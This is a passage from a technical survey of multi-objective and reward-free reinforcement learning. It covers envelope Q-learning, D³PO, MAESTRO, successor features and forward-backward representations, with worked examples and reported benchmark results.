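The theorem guarantees the right scores, but not a particular return vector. At a weight of 0.5, the robot's policies A and B tie, so a converged critic may predict either policy's return vector. The theorem also assumes exact updates for every state, action and weight vector, which no neural network performs. It doesn't show that envelope updates learn faster than separate ones.

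The evidence for faster learning is experimental. Yang and colleagues tested both methods on a binary tree with 64 leaves, each holding a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients, where every leaf is best for some weight vector. They scored how completely and accurately each method recovered the best leaves, with 1 as a perfect score. Envelope Q-learning reached 0.987 and separate updates 0.914. Both did worse on a tree with 128 leaves, although envelope Q-learning stayed ahead. On a simpler task, in which a submarine hunts for treasure, the scores were 0.994 and 0.989. In the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, average utility was 321 for envelope Q-learning and 163 for separate updates, but the standard deviations over five runs were 147 and 78.

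### What came after

Envelope Q-learning compares every available action each time it computes a target. This works when the choice is between turning left and right, but not when the agent must set the exact torque at six joints. Its successors in robotics therefore train a second network, the actor, to output an action directly. They improve the actor using value estimates from the first network, the critic.

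Q-Pensieve keeps the search over weight vectors but moves it to the actor's update. It also searches over critics saved earlier in training. To improve the actor for w, it scores predictions for w and four other random weight vectors, using a store of four critics. An old critic is useful because it describes a policy the agent once had, which may have suited w better than the current one. (Successor features, which separate where an agent will go from the rewards it finds there, allow a similar reuse of old policies.)

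Hung and colleagues suspected that policies trained for a single weight vector sometimes got stuck, which may explain how one shared network could beat them. They trained single-objective agents for 100,000 steps, then switched them to Q-Pensieve's update with critics saved from another run. This helped the agents escape poor policies.

PD-MORL handles objectives on different scales by multiplying each action's weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the return vector, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. Basaklar and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and two actions worth (0.9, 1) and (0.1, 10). The weighted sums are 0.91 and 1.09, so the second action scores higher even though the user cares mostly about the first objective. Multiplying by the cosine changes the scores to 0.68 and 0.13, so the first action scores higher. That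 may be what the user meant, but the first action doesn't have the highest weighted return, so PD-MORL changes what is being optimized as well as how.

On the tree task with 128 leaves, PD-MORL's hypervolume was 78% larger than that of envelope Q-learning. On the walking robot, it was 12% larger than PG-MORL's, and PD-MORL used one network of 340,000 parameters where PG-MORL used 263 policies. PD-MORL did worse than PG-MORL on a hopping robot, where some of the solutions it uses to calibrate the angles were poor. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) reports that PD-MORL used fewer environment steps than PG-MORL but so much more computation time that running it for as many steps was impractical.

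CAPQL is the algorithm that Lu and colleagues built around their entropy bonus. It trains one weight-conditioned critic and actor.

In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022), the user asks for a return vector instead of giving a weight vector. The network learns by imitation to repeat a past episode's actions when given the return that episode achieved. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the network's inputs when it runs as the state, the return still wanted and the number of steps left. If the robot should collect (5, 5) in ten steps and its first step brings (1, 0), the next request is for (4, 5) in nine steps.

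This method doesn't compute a weighted sum, so it can reproduce a policy like C that no weight vector selects. However, the user has to know which returns are achievable. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, the method may also imitate actions that succeeded only by luck.

### When weightings interfere and behaviours collapse

A weight-conditioned policy uses the same parameters for every user, so an update that improves behaviour for someone who prefers speed can worsen it for someone who prefers to save energy. Basaklar and colleagues concede that PD-MORL must therefore make cautious updates, and may miss parts of the Pareto front on very large problems. Gradients can also conflict within a single weighting. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the gradients for different objectives pointed in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps on robot-control tasks.

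Collapse is a more visible failure, in which the network behaves much the same way whatever weights it receives. If the delivery robot always runs A, its achieved utility over evenly spread weights is 5 instead of 7. Ambadkar and colleagues found in tests that several earlier methods collapsed to a single trade-off on a simulated humanoid.

Their own method, D³PO (decomposed, diversity-driven policy optimisation), builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and changes two things. PPO is a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour, so it cannot reuse old transitions under new weights. For each action taken, PPO estimates an advantage, how much better the action was than the policy's average. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but a limit called clipping removes the incentive to raise an action's probability further once it has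 risen by a set proportion, often 20%.

Earlier PPO methods add up the weighted advantages and then clip the result. D³PO clips each objective's term separately and then applies the weights. Suppose an action has an advantage of +6 for speed and −2 for energy, and the weights are equal. If the action's probability has risen by 10%, clipping has no effect, and both methods push the probability up with a strength of 2. If it has risen by 30%, the earlier methods clip the combined advantage of +2 and stop pushing. D³PO clips only the speed term, so the energy term still pushes the probability down with a strength of 1.

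Ambadkar and colleagues report that adding advantages before clipping cancels up to 50–65% of their total size. That figure overstates what their method, D³PO, can recover, because D³PO adds the same opposing terms whenever clipping is inactive. They acknowledge in their analysis that the two orders are then equivalent, so the benefit of changing the order must come from the steps where clipping applies.

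The other change is a penalty against collapse. For each weight vector w, the algorithm picks a nearby one, w′, and adds

( KL(π(·|s, w) ‖ π(·|s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁ )²

to the quantity it minimises. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the last term is the distance between the weight vectors multiplied by a constant α. The penalty is zero only if behaviour changes in proportion to the weights. Under a weighted sum this is often the wrong aim, since the delivery robot should run A at both 0.6 and 0.7. The penalty therefore gives up some accuracy to make collapse less likely.

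To test each part, Ambadkar and colleagues removed one at a time in runs of 1.5 million steps. The table gives hypervolume in units of 100,000:

| Simulated robot | Full D³PO | Weights applied before clipping | No diversity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.76 | 1.50 | 2.32 |
| Ant | 1.91 | 1.53 | 1.86 |
| Hopper | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

Removing either part collapsed the front to a single point on the humanoid but made little difference on the hopper. In the main comparison, which gave every method 5 million steps, D³PO achieved a utility of 556 on the humanoid, against 367 for the best alternative. On a building-control task with nine objectives, its lead was only about 2%.

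### Where to combine the objectives

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, tested the order of operations more directly. They trained humanoids to walk while following a weight vector over five aspects of style, such as energy use, arm swing and smoothness. A separate reward for the walking task had a fixed weight. They compared three versions of PPO, which combined the objectives in the reward, in the advantages before clipping, or in the loss after clipping, as D³PO does. They trained each version three times in each of two simulators, for 1.2 billion steps per run.

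| Where the objectives combine | ProtoMotions: hypervolume | ProtoMotions: average utility | MimicKit: hypervolume | MimicKit: average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.316 | 0.763 | 0.238 | 0.769 |
| Advantage | 0.109 | 0.568 | 0.298 | 0.776 |
| Loss | 0.103 | 0.572 | 0.290 | 0.771 |

Combining the objectives in the reward was far better in ProtoMotions but gave the lowest hypervolume in MimicKit. Huang and colleagues did not isolate the cause of this reversal. In ProtoMotions, they also tried PCGrad, which edits conflicting gradients before adding them, and it performed much like combining in the loss. Combining late did consistently improve controllability, meaning that changing one weight disturbed the other objectives less.

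The bottom two rows are the most useful comparison for D³PO because they differ only in whether clipping comes after or before the weighting. Their results are almost the same in both simulators, whereas in the D³PO tests, weighting after clipping more than doubled hypervolume on the humanoid. The studies used different tasks and very different amounts of training, so late weighting may help mainly when training experience is limited, though neither study tests that explanation. The evidence so far doesn't support late weighting as a general rule.

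### Which weights to train on

Standard training maximises the average score over the weight vectors it draws, so a policy can do poorly on a rarely drawn weight vector with little effect on that average. Even if all weight vectors are drawn equally often, the policy may still do poorly on some, because some need more training than others. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) show in *Which Preferences to Train On?* how much this matters for a language model. They put the weights into the prompt as text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train with PPO on the weighted scores of separate reward models.

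In a comparison of three ways of drawing the weights, the best one depended on the objectives, and nobody could have known before training which it would be. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it worked worst and collapsed the Pareto front, while drawing mostly extreme weights recovered the front.

Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution of weights as training proceeds. It sets up a game between the policy and an adversary that controls the distribution:

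maximise over policies, minimise over α: the average of w · J(w), with w drawn from Dir(α)

J(w) is the policy's average reward vector when its prompt contains w. Dir(α) is a Dirichlet distribution over weight vectors, and its parameters α determine whether it favours balanced weights, weights that nearly ignore some objectives, or weights that emphasise one objective. In each round, the model answers a batch of eight prompts under weights drawn from the current distribution, and the algorithm adjusts α to favour the weights that scored worst. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution. To stop an objective with large reward values from dominating the choice of α, the algorithm uses a smoothed rank of each answer within the batch instead of its raw reward.

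Lee and colleagues used MAESTRO to train Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the weighted reward at the weighting where it did worst was 0.76, against 0.41 for the best competing method. On humour and helpfulness, it was 1.08 against 0.67. Training took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate policies. The adversary helped less on harmlessness and helpfulness, where the best fixed distribution covered about the same range of trade-offs with somewhat lower scores. On a summarisation task whose objectives conflicted little, MAESTRO's hypervolume was level with the best competitor's, and two other methods had higher average weighted reward.

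The adversary's weakness is that a low score may mean either that the policy needs more training at that weight vector or that no policy can score well there. Even a perfect delivery robot scores lowest at equal weights, so the adversary would keep drawing balanced weights long after the robot had nothing left to learn from them. The gap between the achieved score and the best possible score would be a better guide, but the best possible score isn't known during training.

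### Learning trade-offs from recorded behaviour

All the methods so far let the agent act in its environment while it learns. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind envelope Q-learning) instead trains a policy, FP2, on 1.8 million recorded demonstrations from six simulated robot tasks. FP2 is a flow model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case short sequences of states and actions. Its inputs include a weight vector and target returns.

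FP2 is trained in three stages. It first learns from a large mixture of good and bad behaviour. It then trains on only the best recordings, those on the top two layers of the front when ranked by dominance. Finally, it can adapt to new weights or a new task with 1,000 further training steps on a small amount of new data.

The tests left out 30% of the demonstrations, so some ranges of weights were missing from the data. After two stages, FP2 had a larger hypervolume than the best earlier method in 11 of 12 comparisons on expert demonstrations. Over a wider set of 36 comparisons, the median gain in hypervolume was only about 1%, but the solutions were spread more evenly along the front. On the missing weights, FP2 scored 5.69 on a running robot before training on any of them, while the same network trained from scratch on those weights for 1,000 steps scored 4.00. Adaptation raised FP2's score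 on the running robot only slightly, to 5.73, and lowered its score on the hopper from 1.95 to 1.89.

To test transfer between tasks, the researchers trained FP2 on five robots and adapted it to the sixth with the same budget of 1,000 steps. It did better than a network trained from scratch and better than the earlier method given the same data and budget. Yang and colleagues (2026) describe what carries over as a reusable sense of trade-offs, but they acknowledge that they haven't separated this from the effect of learning about movement in general, which could also speed up learning on a new robot. Pre-training the same network on demonstrations with only one objective would help to tell the two effects apart.

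## What can an agent learn before it knows the reward?

Envelope Q-learning, D³PO and the other methods for training one policy let users choose the weights on the objectives after training, but they use the vector reward throughout training. If a user later wants something that none of the objectives measures, such as staying off a street during a market, the agent has to train again. Reward-free training removes the dependence on a predefined reward by letting the agent learn about its environment before people specify one.

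### The price of being ready for any reward

In the problem that Jin and colleagues posed, an agent explores an environment with S states and A actions for K episodes of H steps each. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent succeeds if, with high probability, its records are good enough to compute a policy for every reward function, with each policy's return within ε of the best possible for that function. The theoretical question is how large K has to be.

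Their algorithm explores using artificial rewards. For each state and each step of the episode, it sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else, then runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to find policies that reach that state at that step. Next, it records many episodes, each under a policy drawn at random from this collection. Once the real reward is known, the algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in these episodes, then uses any standard planning method to compute a policy for the estimated environment.

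Some states are so hard to reach that the agent will never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues show that the agent can ignore a state at any step where no policy reaches it with probability above ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and the agent can earn at most H after reaching any of them. Ignoring these states therefore changes the return by at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2.

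For small ε, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε². When the reward is known, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by at least S, or about a thousand for a robot with 1,000 states.

The extra factor reflects how much the agent has to learn about each action. Suppose an action takes the delivery robot to one of 100 streets, all equally likely, and the robot tries it 10,000 times. If a reward fixed in advance is 1 on half of the streets and 0 on the rest, the robot only needs to estimate the combined probability of that half. The errors for individual streets largely cancel, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.005. But the guarantee has to cover every reward, including one that is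 1 on exactly the streets the robot visited more often than expected. For that reward, the errors are all overestimates and add up to about 0.04. Reducing this to 0.005 would take about 64 times as much data.

In general, with n tries and S possible next states, the error is around 1/√n for a fixed reward and √(S/n) for the worst-case reward, so the worst case needs about S times as many tries for the same accuracy. Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from states where each action leads to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities.

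### When only the weights are missing

A user of a multi-objective agent usually wants much less than readiness for any reward. For preference-free exploration, where only the weights arrive late, Wu and colleagues prove that with d objectives the agent needs at most on the order of

min{d, S} · H³SA/ε²

episodes. With two objectives and 1,000 states, the extra factor is 2 instead of 1,000. If there are as many objectives as pairs of states and actions, their weighted sums can represent every reward function, and the factor of S returns.

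The agent needs less data because a weighted sum of two objectives has only one adjustable number, which can't be tailored to 100 separate errors. To prove this, Wu and colleagues cover the set of weight vectors with a fine grid. Neighbouring weight vectors give nearly the same returns, so being accurate at every grid point is enough. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, but the data needed to be accurate at all of them at once grows only with the logarithm of that number, and so roughly in proportion to d.

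During exploration, the algorithm sets all the weights to zero and gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so knowing the objectives hardly affects where the agent goes. It mainly helps the designer work out how soon the agent can stop exploring. The result also covers some nonlinear ways of combining objectives, as long as they combine the rewards at each step, but not scores computed from total returns, such as the lowest return on any objective.

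Wu and colleagues give a lower bound with the same factor min{d, S}, which would make the dependence on d unavoidable. Wang (2026) points out in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* that a lemma in the proof of this bound doesn't hold as stated. When the weights sum to one, all the actions in the lemma's example score within 2ε/d of each other. With two or more objectives, this gap is at most ε, so any of the actions is good enough and the agent doesn't need data to tell them apart.

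Wang also proves that the cost can grow much more slowly if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state and action. The number of simulator queries is then on the order of

(SAH³/ε²) · min{S, log(ed)}

up to logarithms in the other quantities, where e is the base of natural logarithms and H now stands for 1/(1 − γ). Wang proves a matching lower bound too. The factor is about 1.7 for two objectives, 2.6 for five and 7.9 for a thousand, so the improvement matters mainly when there are many objectives.

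The logarithm comes from a different way of covering the weighted sums, which draws k objectives at random, using the weights as probabilities, and takes the plain average of their rewards. With k of about log(4SA)/(2η²), some such draw comes within η of the weighted sum at every state and action. There are at most dᵏ possible draws, and the logarithm of dᵏ is k log d. Using this cover directly at the final accuracy would require far too much data, because k becomes huge when η is small. Wang avoids this by moving from coarse approximations to finer ones and bounding the error of each small change.

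A simulator lets an agent sample any state directly, so these results don't settle how many samples an agent needs when it must travel through the environment. For such agents, Wang's comparison of published bounds includes one that grows logarithmically with the number of rewards in a finite, known list, but that bound doesn't cover all weighted sums of those rewards.

All these bounds depend on the number of states, which is enormous for a robot with a camera. Theorists therefore also study linear Markov decision processes, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of a limited number of known features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extended the two-phase problem to this setting. Wagenmaker, Chen and Simchowitz (2022), in *Reward-free RL Is No Harder Than Reward-aware RL*, then showed that the gap found in tables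 of states disappears in this setting, where learning without the reward requires no more data in the worst case than learning with it.

Hu and Yu (2026), in *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration*, extend the linear theory to several objectives. They warn against the common shortcut of waiting for the weights, combining the recorded outcomes into one number and learning from that. The result can be statistically unreliable, presumably because weights chosen after the data is collected can line up with its errors, as the reward for over-visited streets did. Their method keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines the estimates when a user supplies weights. It has strong guarantees and avoids a computationally demanding search over all possible weight vectors.

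### Successor features and the return vector

Even with perfect records, the agent has to compute a new policy for each reward. In a large environment, this can take as long as training from scratch. Successor features avoid much of this work by storing what a policy will encounter separately from how much reward those encounters bring.

Let φ be a vector of features that describes each step, such as the robot's speed and the energy it saves. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of these features that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following π:

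ψ^π(s, a) = average of [ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

If the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, w · φ, then the expected return is w · ψ^π(s, a), where ψ^π(s, a) is the expected total of the features after taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Computing the same policy's expected return for a new w therefore requires only a new multiplication. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) calls the corresponding total from the start of a run the "feature occupancy".

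In a multi-objective task, the designer can use the objectives as the features. Then φ is the vector reward, and its expected discounted total from the start is the policy's return vector. The delivery robot's two extreme policies, A and B, have successor features of (9, 1) and (1, 9) at the start. For a new user with weights (0.6, 0.4), A scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8 and B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2, so the robot can work out without further training that it should run A.

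Generalised policy improvement gets more out of the same stored policies by choosing afresh in every state. For each action, the agent looks up how well it would do by taking that action and then following each stored policy. It takes the action with the highest score:

π(s) = the action a that maximises [ max over stored policies πᵢ of w · ψ^πᵢ(s, a) ]

The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy. If the agent takes the highest-scoring action and then follows the stored policy that gave this score, it does at least as well as any stored policy would from the same state. Choosing again in the next state can only help, and the same argument applies at every later step.

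The improvement can be large when a task has parts that suit different policies. Suppose the robot's run now has two legs and that it can drive fast on one and slowly on the other, which it couldn't do before. Ignoring discounting, the legs bring these returns:

| | First leg | Second leg | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout (A) | (7, 1) | (2, 0) | (9, 1) |
| Slow throughout (B) | (0, 3) | (1, 6) | (1, 9) |

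At the start, the robot evaluates driving fast and then following B. This would give (7, 1) + (1, 6) = (8, 7), which scores 7.6 for a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), while following A throughout scores 5.8. The robot therefore drives fast on the first leg. On the second, driving slowly scores 3.0 and driving fast scores 1.2, so it slows down and collects (8, 7) in total, without having been trained to drive this way.

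The guarantee compares the result only with the stored policies, so the result may still be worse than the best possible policy. A common extension therefore trains a single network ψ(s, a, z), where z is a vector of weights on the features, and the agent takes the action with the highest z · ψ(s, a, z). If a user gives only examples of the reward, a least-squares fit finds the z whose weighted features best match them.

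Successor features can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) points out that an agent meant to reach any location would need one feature for every location.

### From features to visits

Touati and Ollivier predict where the agent will go, which removes the need to choose features. The successor measure M^π(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′, counted from the next state onward, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. They count visits to state-action pairs, but the formulas here count visits to states, which is enough when the reward depends only on the state the agent reaches.

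If the agent receives r(s′) on each visit to s′, its expected return is the number of visits times the reward, added over all states:

Q^π(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′)

The successor measure of a policy is therefore enough to evaluate that policy on any reward. Chen and colleagues start from this fact in MORL-FB, their method for conflicting objectives. But the best policy differs from reward to reward, and evaluating one policy is not enough to find it.

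Forward-backward representations solve this with two functions, each of which outputs a vector of d numbers. The forward function F(s, a, z) describes where the agent is heading, and the backward function B(s′) describes how the agent can reach s′. (Here d is the length of these vectors, not the number of objectives.) The vector z labels a policy π_z. Suppose that for every z the two functions reproduce the successor measure exactly:

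M^π_z(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

Substituting this into the formula for Q gives

Q^π_z(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · Σ B(s′) r(s′)

The sum on the right no longer involves the policy. It compresses the whole reward function into d numbers, called the reward embedding: z_r = Σ B(s′) r(s′). Touati and Ollivier then define each policy so that it takes the action with the highest F · z:

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

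When z = z_r, the value of each action under π_z is exactly F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, the quantity that π_z maximises. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own values in every state, which makes it optimal by a standard result in reinforcement learning. So if F and B are exact, a user can choose any reward, compute z_r by adding up B(s′)r(s′), and run the optimal policy immediately.

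### A junction with two exits

For example, a robot at a junction, J, can turn left onto a fast road, X, or right onto a slow road, Y, and then stays on that road forever. With γ = 0.9, staying forever amounts to 10 discounted visits, so turning left gives 10 visits to X and none to Y, and turning right gives the reverse.

Two dimensions are enough to represent this exactly. Let B(X) = (1, 0), B(Y) = (0, 1) and B(J) = (0, 0). Then F is (10, 0) for turning left and (0, 10) for turning right. F doesn't depend on z here because the robot has no choices left after the junction.

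Suppose each step on X brings a vector reward of (0.9, 0.1) and each step on Y brings (0.1, 0.9). Turning left has the return vector (9, 1) and turning right has (1, 9), just like policies A and B. For a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), a step on X is worth 0.58 and a step on Y is worth 0.42, so z_r = (0.58, 0.42). Turning left scores 5.8 and turning right scores 4.2, as before. If the fast road closes and each step on X now brings a reward of −1, while each step on Y brings 0, z_r becomes (−1, 0). Turning left now scores −10 and turning right scores 0, so the robot turns right, even though road closures weren't among the objectives.

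### How F and B learn

In practice, F and B are neural networks that learn from recorded transitions. They rely on a Bellman equation for visits: the number of visits to s′ from now on equals one if the next state is s′, plus γ times the number of visits after that. The training loss, which Bendib and colleagues give in its usual form, is

average of [ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) − γ F̄(s₁, π_z(s₁), z) · B̄(s′) ]² − 2 × average of [ F(s, a, z) · B(s₁) ]

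Here (s, a, s₁) is a recorded transition from s to s₁, s′ is another recorded state drawn separately, and z is a random vector. F̄ and B̄ are slowly changing copies of the networks, which keep the target steady. The squared term keeps the predicted visits before and after a step consistent. The subtracted term raises the prediction for the state the robot reached. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes this term as an anchor. Without it, the networks could minimize the squared term by predicting zero visits everywhere.

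The loss uses states drawn from the recordings, so F · B learns the number of visits to s′ divided by how common s′ is in the recordings. To compensate, the reward embedding is the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the recordings instead of the sum.

The robot always stays on the fast road X. Suppose a third of the recorded states are X. Let m be the prediction F · B for visits from X to X, and let m̄ be the copy's prediction. The part of the loss that involves m is (m − 0.9m̄)²/3 − 2m, which is smallest at m = 3 + 0.9m̄. Starting from zero, repeated updates give 3, 5.7, 8.13, approaching 30. Multiplying these values by one third gives 1, 1.9, 2.71, approaching 10, the correct number of visits. The robot never moves from X to Y, so the loss has no subtracted term for Y, and the prediction for Y stays at zero.

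With only three states, each prediction can converge separately. In a large environment, changing F changes the policy, which changes the visits that F and B should predict. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out this circular dependency. The derivation proves that an exact solution gives optimal policies, but not that training will find one.

The method is reward-free by the definition used here, because the algorithm generates its own training tasks and nobody supplies a reward. The label is debatable, though, and *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free" because each random z drawn during training stands for a task.

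Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With enough dimensions, it reached target locations about as reliably as methods trained specifically to reach targets. It also handled requests that those methods couldn't take on after training, such as reaching a target while avoiding forbidden places, or going to the nearer of two targets. Touati and Ollivier compared success rates only for single targets and showed the more complex requests as examples.

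### Where the representation falls short

An exact representation may need as many dimensions as there are pairs of states and actions. With fewer, different rewards can have the same embedding. Suppose the junction has a third exit, to a road W, and the designer allows only one dimension. Training might produce B(X) = 1, B(Y) = −1 and B(W) = 0. A reward for reaching W then has an embedding of zero, the same as no reward, so it doesn't steer the robot toward W.

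Touati and Ollivier expected small representations to mainly blur local detail, and they saw this in their maze experiments. With 25 dimensions, the agent often stopped right beside its target, while 75 dimensions gave a much sharper picture of where the target was. About 100 were enough for navigation in Ms. Pac-Man. They also prove that if the average error in F · B is at most ε, the policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. At γ = 0.9, this bound is 30ε times the largest reward, so even modest errors can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

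Adding dimensions cannot make up for missing data. The reward embedding is an average over recorded states, so a reward in an unrecorded state contributes nothing unless the network happens to generalise correctly. Jin and colleagues' exploration algorithm is proven to visit every state that matters. The forward-backward method has no such proof and needs a separate solution to the exploration problem.

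Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, show that performance depends heavily on the amount of training data. They trained agents on recordings of simulated robots, then gave them tasks such as walking and jumping. The standard forward-backward agent scored 661 on a two-legged walker and 671 on a four-legged robot when trained on the full recordings from one exploration method. It scored 264 and 176 when trained on a random sample of 100,000 transitions.

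Zheng and colleagues trace part of the trouble to actions that don't appear in the data. The loss evaluates F at π_z(s₁), the action that the current policy would take next, which may be one of these. Since the policy picks whichever action has the highest predicted value, it tends to pick actions whose values the network overestimates, and the loss then feeds the overestimates back into training. When they examined trained networks, they found enormous predictions and many negative ones, even though F predicts a number of visits, which can't be negative.

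The BREEZE method estimates the value of the next state using only recorded actions, keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and uses more expressive networks. It beat the standard method in all 12 combinations of robot and dataset with the full recordings, and in 11 of 12 with the small samples. On the small samples that produced the scores of 264 and 176, BREEZE scored 525 and 474.

It is less clear which change produced the improvement. Replacing BREEZE's diffusion policy, which can represent several very different good actions, with a simpler one lowered its score on the four-legged robot from 725 to 530, below the standard method's 671. The same change raised the walker's score slightly. The tests that removed single components kept the restriction to recorded actions, so they don't show how much that restriction contributed. For the full recordings, Zheng and colleagues also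 report the best score that each method reached during training, but a user who doesn't yet have a reward couldn't know when to stop training to get that score.

How algorithms sample z also matters. They usually draw it evenly from all directions, but a robot's body allows only certain kinds of movement, so most directions in a large space describe tasks on which every behaviour scores about the same. Bendib and colleagues prove that the average variance in returns between policies is the total variance of the achievable behaviours divided by the number of dimensions of z. If those behaviours vary in only two directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average variance in returns is 1 when z has two dimensions and 0.02 when it has 100. At 0.02, the noise of training easily hides differences between good and bad behaviour.

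Their remedy is to take the training tasks from the data. They cut the recordings into stretches, add up the discounted features in each one, and use the direction of the resulting vector as z. Across several environments and methods, this improved performance on new tasks by 20% on average. This suggests that many failures come from wasted training rather than from the representation. However, the method favours tasks that resemble recorded behaviour, so it may help less when a user wants something unlike anything in the data.

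### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Even a perfect forward-backward representation covers only goals that add up rewards over time. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) consider a wider class of goals, which includes any differentiable function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. Examples are visiting all states as evenly as possible and matching another agent's behaviour. A smooth Tchebycheff score of the average returns also belongs to this class, because these frequencies determine the average returns.

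Such goals may require randomness. At the junction, a user who wants equal average returns on speed and energy needs the robot to turn left half the time, which gives (5, 5). The standard policy, like the best policy under a weighted sum, makes the same turn every time unless the two turns tie, and even then it may always turn left. The robot may therefore have no z that produces (5, 5), even though F and B are exact. Bagatella and colleagues prove the general point using one state, two actions and the goal of using both actions equally.

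The standard method finds a best deterministic policy for each reward. This is enough for ordinary rewards, since some deterministic policy is always optimal for them, but the best policy for another kind of goal may not be among those the method finds.

The soft version adds a bonus for entropy, as Lu and colleagues did to smooth the weighted sum. The robot at the junction then turns left half the time if the two roads are worth the same, which gives (5, 5). It turns left gradually more often as X becomes worth more. The length of z controls how random the policy is. After rescaling, the policy is completely random when the length is zero and approaches the standard method's deterministic policy as the length approaches one.

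Assuming exact training, Bagatella and colleagues prove that for any differentiable function of the visits, some z gives a policy that comes as close as desired to the best one. The proof doesn't supply a formula for that z, so the agent has to search for it. In their experiments, the algorithm drew 1,024 candidates for z, estimated the visits of each one's policy, scored these estimates on the user's goal and kept the candidate with the best score. The search takes no new training, but it needs accurate estimates of the visits.

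The first tests used a simple environment where the agent jumps to a point of its choice and stays there. The table compares the two versions, using either F · B to estimate the visits or a separate generative model trained for the purpose:

| Goal | Standard, F · B | Soft, F · B | Standard, separate model | Soft, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
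| Imitating a random agent | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Spreading visits evenly | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The soft version did well on the last two goals only with the separate model, so having the right policy available isn't much use if the agent can't recognise it. Bagatella and colleagues ran only three repetitions, and the constrained result varied widely across the runs.

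On larger simulated robots, the soft version roughly matched the standard one on ordinary rewards once its policies were nearly deterministic. It did far better on goals that depend on actions as well as states, such as making both as varied as possible, where random actions help directly. Its lead was smaller on goals that depend only on states, and the two versions performed about equally on one walker task that involved imitating another agent's states.

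Like smooth Tchebycheff scoring, the soft version works with averages over runs, so it doesn't help a user who judges every run separately.

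## Does reward-free learning help when objectives conflict?

A weight vector w turns the vector reward r at each step into an ordinary reward, w · r, so an agent that can optimize any reward can also optimize every weighting of every set of objectives. In principle, a forward-backward agent could learn its functions F and B without rewards and then follow the preferences of every user of a multi-objective task.

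Chen and colleagues tested the plain forward-backward method on six simulated robots, mostly with poor results. On Ant3d, where a four-legged robot has to balance speed in two directions against energy use, it achieved a utility of 10, while Q-Pensieve, a weight-conditioned method, reached 1,810. Chen and colleagues' own method, MORL-FB, keeps F and B but uses the objectives during training, and it reached 3,430. Whether this is a success for reward-free learning depends on which parts of MORL-FB produce the gain.

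### Why the plain method did badly

The plain method draws its training embeddings z at random, and very few of them have anything to do with the objectives. The embedding of a user's weighted reward is

z_w = average of B(s, a) (w · r(s, a)) = Hw

where H is a table with one column per objective, and each column is the embedding of that objective alone. Every z_w is a weighted sum of these columns. With d objectives, the embeddings therefore span at most d dimensions, however long z is. MORL-FB's default length is 300. For two objectives, all the useful embeddings lie in one plane, and a random vector in 300 dimensions has on average only 2/300 of its squared length in that plane.

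The random vectors also determine where the agent goes while it collects data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent spends too little time in the states that matter for the objectives.

The plain method did better on a humanoid with five objectives, where it had the second-largest hypervolume of the eleven methods tested and the fourth-highest utility.

### Training near the objectives

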